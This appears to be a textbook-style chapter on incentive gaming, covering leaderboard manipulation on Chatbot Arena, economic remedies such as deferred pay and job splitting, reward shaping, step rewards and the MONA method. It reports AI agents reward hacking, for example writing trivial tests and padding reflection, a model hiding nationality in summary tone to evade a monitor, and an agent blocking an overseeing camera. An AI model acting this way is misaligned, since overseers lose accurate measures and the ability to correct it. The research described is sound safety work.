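Developers are agents too, and they compete for customers partly through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. The released version later ranked 32nd.

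*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. A developer can gain from this even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 equally good models each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, and the developer can publish that rating and withhold the rest.

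Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of data from the Arena. With the most Arena data, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its score on a general knowledge exam did not improve. The training raised the measure much more than the broader ability that many customers take it to represent, which is distortion in Baker's sense. The training still had some value, because conversational style matters to some customers.

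Developers have no contract that pays them for their place on the Arena, so their incentive resembles the maintainer's career concerns. Tuning would not distort the ranking if every developer did it equally, as with Hennessy and Goodhart's loan applicants. But Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had far more private tests and Arena data than anyone else.

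## What reduces gaming when the final outcome comes late or never?

The simplest remedy is to reward the measure less. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weaker rewards are better when measured work displaces valuable unmeasured work. Caseworkers at the job-training center in Corpus Christi went on favoring applicants with poor prospects, possibly because they could not receive awards as pay.

Weaker incentives reduce the measured work. Bonuses raised output in the Fujian factories, and English patients waited less under strict targets, so weaker incentives would have lost part of those gains. Abolishing the feature bonus would also leave the maintainer's career concerns in place.

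### Splitting jobs and limiting other activities

Gaming arises partly because the same person does both easily measured and hard-to-measure work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer dividing many small tasks between two people should make each task one person's responsibility. The employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to the other, even if the two are equally good at everything. The person with the easily measured tasks should then have stronger incentives and work harder.

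Suppose two programmers each work 40 hours a week on a fixed wage, or 50 if a bonus rewards the extra time. If both write features and maintain code, any bonus for features will draw them away from maintenance, so their employer pays fixed wages and gets 80 hours of work. If one only writes features and the other only maintains code, the employer can pay the first a bonus without reducing maintenance, and gets 90 hours.

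Dividing the tasks between people creates extra work if doing one makes the other easier. A programmer who has just read some code to add a feature can tidy it more easily than a colleague, who would have to read it first. The division also leaves maintenance unmeasured, so the second programmer needs some other reason to do it well.

An employer can also encourage a task by removing whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most when the work they want done is hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during business hours, because the commission gives her a reason to return to selling. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no such incentive, so stricter rules make sense for him. By the same reasoning, people who work from home should have more of their pay tied to performance.

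The evidence for this is thin. Holmstrom and Milgrom say the prediction about home working fits casual observation. They also reinterpret the finding that electronics companies employ their own salespeople when sales performance is hard to measure. They suggest this is because an employer can more easily forbid its own staff than an independent agent to sell competitors' products.

Developers can restrict AI agents in a similar way, for example by making test files read-only. This completely prevents agents from cheating by editing the tests, but developers can only block the methods of cheating they anticipate.

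### Paying later

If the outcome arrives late, the employer can pay late too. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies how long the employer should wait. In the paper's model, the employee acts once and evidence about what she did builds up afterward, so the employer has better evidence if he waits. But the employee is more impatient than he is, so a delayed dollar loses more value for her than for him.

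Suppose tidying the code costs the maintainer $1,000 worth of effort. Tidy code has a 90 percent chance of getting through each year without a major failure, and neglected code has a 60 percent chance. Her employer promises a bonus if no major failure occurs before a certain date. If that date is a year away, neglected code would earn the bonus two thirds as often as tidy code. Tidying therefore gains her only a third of what the bonus is worth, so it must be worth $3,000 to her. In general it must be worth

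cost of tidying / (1 − pₙ/pₜ),

where pₙ and pₜ are the chances that neglected and tidy code survive until the payment date. The table also shows what the bonus costs the employer if each year of delay makes a dollar of value to her 10 or 30 percent more expensive for him to provide.

| Years until payment | Tidy code survives | Neglected code survives | Value the bonus must have for her | Cost to employer at 10% | Cost to employer at 30% |
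|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | $3,000 | $3,300 | $3,900 |
| 2 | 81% | 36% | $1,800 | $2,178 | $3,042 |
| 3 | 73% | 22% | $1,421 | $1,891 | $3,122 |
| 4 | 66% | 13% | $1,246 | $1,825 | $3,559 |
| 5 | 59% | 8% | $1,152 | $1,855 | $4,276 |

He should wait four years in the first case and two in the second. In continuous time, he should wait until the quality of the evidence, 1 − pₙ/pₜ, grows no faster than the cost of the agent's impatience.

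This rule applies when the agent does not mind risk and the employer is paying her more than she could earn elsewhere. The 2019 version of the paper covers other cases. If she has a good outside offer, the employer has to promise a valuable package anyway. A larger bonus requires less evidence, so he can pay sooner, and sometimes he should pay part early and part late. If she dislikes risk, he should spread her pay over more dates and require better results for the same amount as time passes.

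Companies' behavior is consistent with the theory. The same version cites a study by Gopalan and others in which executives waited longer for their pay at companies that had more growth opportunities and did more research, where early results probably reveal less. This does not show that waiting reduced gaming. Deferring pay can even create a new opportunity for gaming, as it did when chief executives cut investment in the quarters when their shares vested.

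A clawback is a variation in which the employer pays at once and takes the money back if the results turn out badly. The agent does not have to wait, but she may have spent the money or moved abroad by the time the employer tries to recover it. Hoffmann and his coauthors leave out clawbacks because they assume that payments only go from the employer to the agent.

### Tolerating early failure

Early results can be misleading when a principal wants people to try something new. Gustavo Manso made this argument in *Motivating Innovation* (2011), and the 2019 version of *Only Time Will Tell* illustrates it with an example. Suppose a scientist can follow a familiar line of research, which succeeds half the time in any year, or try a new one, which succeeds a third of the time in the first year and five ninths of the time in the second.

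| Results in years one and two | Probability on the familiar line | Probability on the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 19% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 15% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 37% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |

A failure followed by a success is the best evidence that the scientist tried the new line of research, so a funder who wants exploration should reward that pattern most. Two successes are more likely on the familiar line. A funder who dropped everyone who failed in the first year would lose two thirds of the explorers but only half of the others, and scientists who knew this would have a reason not to explore.

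*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has short review cycles and asks for results defined in advance. According to MIT News, NIH grants last three to five years and stop at once if the agency does not renew them.

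The researchers followed 73 scientists from when they began receiving HHMI funding, between 1993 and 1995, through 2006. Because these scientists were already distinguished, the researchers compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT grants for highly promising projects, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. For each scientist, they counted papers among the most cited 5 percent and 1 percent in the field, and looked for new keywords as a sign of new subjects.

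Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group and moved in more novel research directions. The method accounts for fixed differences in talent, but HHMI chose whom to fund and may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. The two funders also differ in ways other than patience, so the study is better evidence for HHMI's whole approach than for tolerance of failure alone. Citations, used here to gauge impact, are themselves an interim measure of a discovery's value, though these scientists' funding did not depend on them in the short run.

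The drawback of tolerance is that the funder goes on supporting some people who will never succeed. HHMI can limit this by choosing people carefully at the start. Careful selection would be harder for a job-training program with hundreds of centers.

### Relying on judgment

An employer who cannot measure good structure may still recognize it when he reads the code. A bonus based on his overall opinion is harder to game than one based on a published formula, because the maintainer does not know exactly what the employer will notice. Ederer and colleagues describe a similar argument in law. Courts often prefer somewhat vague standards to specific rules, and the legal scholar David Weisbach has argued that vagueness makes tax rules harder to exploit.

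Judgment can be distorted too. A manager may favor people he likes, or give everyone a similar rating to avoid an argument. His staff can also put effort into influencing his opinion instead of into productive work. Economists including Paul Milgrom and John Roberts have studied this kind of office politics, and a bonus that depends on the manager's opinion gives people more reason to engage in it. Even people with nothing to gain from misjudging can be misled, as the Air Force Academy's students seem to have been when they evaluated their professors.

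If the maintainer's bonus depends on her employer's opinion, she also has to trust him, because he can save money by claiming to be disappointed. She could prove she had earned a bonus that depended on a count. He may resist the temptation because he wants to keep his staff, but she has to believe that he will.

### Keeping the agent guessing

Examiners keep exam questions secret so that students have to study the whole syllabus, not just the topics that will come up. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service tests in 1830, and Bevan and Hood proposed making the assessment of English hospitals more random.

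Ederer and his coauthors worked out when it helps. In their model, an agent has two tasks, and only she knows which one she finds easier. The principal wants a balance of both. If he announces fixed weights for the two measures, she concentrates too heavily on the easier task. Offering her a choice of contracts does not solve this, because no menu of simple linear contracts gets her to work on both tasks whichever one she finds easier.

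Now suppose the maintainer has ten hours, and a coin toss after she has finished will decide whether her employer pays $100 an hour for features or for tidying. Ten hours of features would earn her either $1,000 or nothing, while five hours of each would earn a certain $500. Both plans average $500, so if she dislikes risk she will divide her time. If she finds features a little easier, she will spend more time on them but still do some tidying. With the same preference and a fixed rate of $50 an hour for both, she would write only features.

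Random weights expose the agent to risk, and the principal has to compensate her for it. He is better off announcing the weights if he already knows which task she prefers, if she hardly minds risk, or if he does not much need her to balance the two tasks. Random weights work best when she only slightly prefers one task, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise. The principal must also have some measure of tidying, because if everyone knows that only features can be counted, the agent will not believe that tidying might be rewarded.

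Most of the practical evidence comes from suggestive cases. *U.S. News* publishes the weights in its ranking of American law schools, which in 2013 included 25 percent for selectivity and 20 percent for placing graduates in jobs. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and others created jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would disclose less about some details of its methods, but it was still publishing the weights three years later, and Ederer and colleagues report no test of whether more secrecy made the schools behave better. The Department of Labor also kept changing its measures of job training, but it did so after centers had learned to exploit the old ones, whereas randomizing is meant to discourage gaming in advance.

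Choosing at random which of two scores to reward would reduce gaming much less for an AI agent in training, because a network is not risk-averse. The random choice has roughly the same effect as rewarding the agent on the average of the two scores. Keeping a test secret can still help, because an agent without access to the test cannot write code that merely recognizes its questions.

### Interim rewards that an agent cannot farm

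AI developers often have a reliable final score but still want interim rewards, because an agent that must complete a hundred correct steps before receiving a reward may never receive one. Interim rewards can speed up learning, but they can also teach the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

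Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of interim reward that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the situation seems to be to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the value now of a reward of 1 that comes one step later. An agent that makes progress gains potential, and it has to pay the potential back if it retreats.

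Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the difference with a cyclist on a short road. The cyclist starts at the first of four points in a row. Each move between neighboring points gives a reward of −1, and the move from the last point to the goal gives a reward of 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). A designer could add a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row, or she could give the four points potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 and the goal a potential of 0.

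| | Original reward | With a bonus of 3 for moving forward | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One forward-and-back loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| To the goal after ten loops | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the ordinary bonus, each loop has a total reward of 1, so the cyclist does best by going back and forth as long as it can. With potentials, each loop has a total reward of -2, the same as without any bonus. Both schemes reward the first move forward equally, so the cyclist still learns early which way to go.

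The reason is that the potentials cancel. On a path from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to the end, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(end) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(end) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every path's total by the same amount and the best path stays the best. In the table, potentials add 9 to both journeys. Ng and his coauthors also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which behavior is best.

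*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potentials are badly wrong, provided that every final situation has a potential of zero. A bad potential slows learning because it sends the agent in unhelpful directions at first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, the extra rewards have the same effect as changing the agent's initial guesses about the value of each action. The agent can then correct those guesses through experience.

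The benefit may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found that potentials sped up learning only slightly, though they were easier to tune than ordinary bonuses. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the same cancellation for systems that control language model agents, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result.

Developers may also want to improve the potentials during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee then no longer applies directly. The potentials cancel only if the one subtracted when the agent leaves a situation is the same as the one added when it entered, so changing a potential in between breaks the cancellation.

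One-time bonuses for reaching milestones are a common compromise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that an agent cannot collect them repeatedly, but that they can still change which path is best. If the cyclist could earn 5 for visiting a landmark two moves off the road, it would lose 4 on the detour and still gain 1 overall.

All of this depends on having a final reward. If nobody ever measures the outcome, every path earns the same total, −Φ(s₀), and the agent has no incentive to choose one over another. If the final reward is a flawed test, potentials preserve the flaw. A coding agent trained to pass tests would learn to pass them sooner but would be no more likely to tidy the code.

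### Rewarding steps or rewarding results

Developers of language models usually use a more direct interim reward. They have people or another model judge each step of the agent's work, and reward the good steps. Rewarding only the result can reinforce mistaken steps that happen to reach the right answer, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and leaves the steps in between open to shortcuts, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Step rewards can correct both problems. But they are still an interim measure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

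Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this by training a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. They trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six others. The tasks ranged from choosing shots to finishing a trailer's sound and transitions, which the researchers call Fine Cut. They trained one version only on the quality of its finished work. For two others, an AI judge also scored each step. In one of these, the step scores kept the same weight throughout training, and in the other the researchers reduced the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates.

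| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per task | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Results only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Results and steps, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Results and steps, weight fading to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the step scores kept rising while the quality of the finished work fell. The judge gave high scores to careful inspection and reflection, so the model inspected and reflected until it ran out of turns. Its score for choosing shots was 0.482, down from 0.657 before any training.

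Fading out the step scores kept most of the good habits and removed the reason to overdo them. The gain over rewarding results alone was largest on Fine Cut, the longest task, where the untrained model's good and bad steps were thoroughly mixed. A single score for the result gives all of those steps the same credit. On the shorter tasks, step scores added little or nothing.

The researchers chose when to fade the scores after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a developer with a new task would not know in advance when to do it. Someone also has to measure the result to see that it is falling. Still, the experiment is useful evidence for the oldest remedy here, a weaker incentive, because step scores that did harm at a constant weight helped when the researchers reduced their weight early enough.

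Developers can also reduce gaming by using the lowest step score as the overall score instead of adding the scores up, which rewards padding. If an argument's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the total is 2.8. Ten more trivial steps scoring 0.9 each would raise the total to 11.8 without fixing the mistake, but the lowest score would still be 0.1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identified adding up scores as a main cause of gaming with step rewards and found that using the minimum substantially reduced gaming.

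### Rewarding foresight instead of consequences

An agent can use early steps in a task to make later steps easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to prevent this without having to detect it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step if high rewards follow at any later point, whereas MONA reinforces it only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

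In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored on those tests. The tests earned reward for being correct, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, often all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but MONA did not credit the test-writing step with the reward that the code later earned by passing easy tests.

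MONA therefore has the same effect on an AI agent as splitting a job has on employees. If one employee writes the tests and another writes the code, the tester has no reason to make the tests easy.

In a second experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time, and they penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The penalty stayed near zero throughout training, so the monitor would not have revealed the problem. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing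 an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but with MONA it did not. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's estimates, the MONA agent did the task less reliably, but with a somewhat longer planning horizon it could still do well without cheating.

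The method depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's estimate with a measured outcome. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and rewarded the summary accordingly, and the hidden signals came back. Better information about results made the incentive worse here, which is unusual. An overseer who looks at consequences before approving a step rewards whatever produced them, including tricks he does not understand.

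MONA cannot prevent gaming that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that lists the expected answers. It also gives the agent a reason to persuade the overseer that a step is wise. Finally, it gives up good strategies along with bad ones. In a 2016 game that the program AlphaGo won against the Go champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have marked the move down, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and his coauthors thought this drawback too great for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They recommended studying the method for more capable systems.

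Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. In data released with the original study, an agent on the grid cheated in 91.5 percent of runs after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of runs. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs.

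That is weak evidence for the safety of learned overseers, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million in the original study, and mostly ran each setting only once. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or learned to cheat.

### Which remedies need the final outcome?

The remedies divide according to whether somebody eventually has to measure the outcome.

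| Remedy | Must the outcome arrive? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay and clawback | Yes | The agent's impatience, or the difficulty of recovering money |
| Tolerating early failure | Yes | Support for people who never succeed |
| Potential-based rewards | Yes, during training | Possibly little gain in speed |
| Step rewards that fade out | Yes, during training | Finding the right moment to fade them |
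| Weaker incentives | No | Less measured work |
| Splitting jobs | No | Lost benefits of one person doing both |
| Limiting other activities | No | Loss of harmless or useful activities |
| Judgment | No | Favoritism and flattery |
| Randomizing the measure | No, but each kind of work needs a measure | Risk for the agent |
| MONA | No | Good strategies that the overseer does not foresee |

The maintainer's employer could use both kinds. In two years he will know how long changes to the code take, so he can defer part of her bonus until then. He may never be able to measure whether a newcomer can read the code, so he has to judge that himself or ask a colleague to, and keep the feature bonus small.

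Without the final outcome, it is hard to check whether a remedy has worked, even if the remedy itself doesn't use the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues knew that MONA produced better code because they had kept a set of good tests out of the training. A principal without such tests would have seen only a drop in the measured score.
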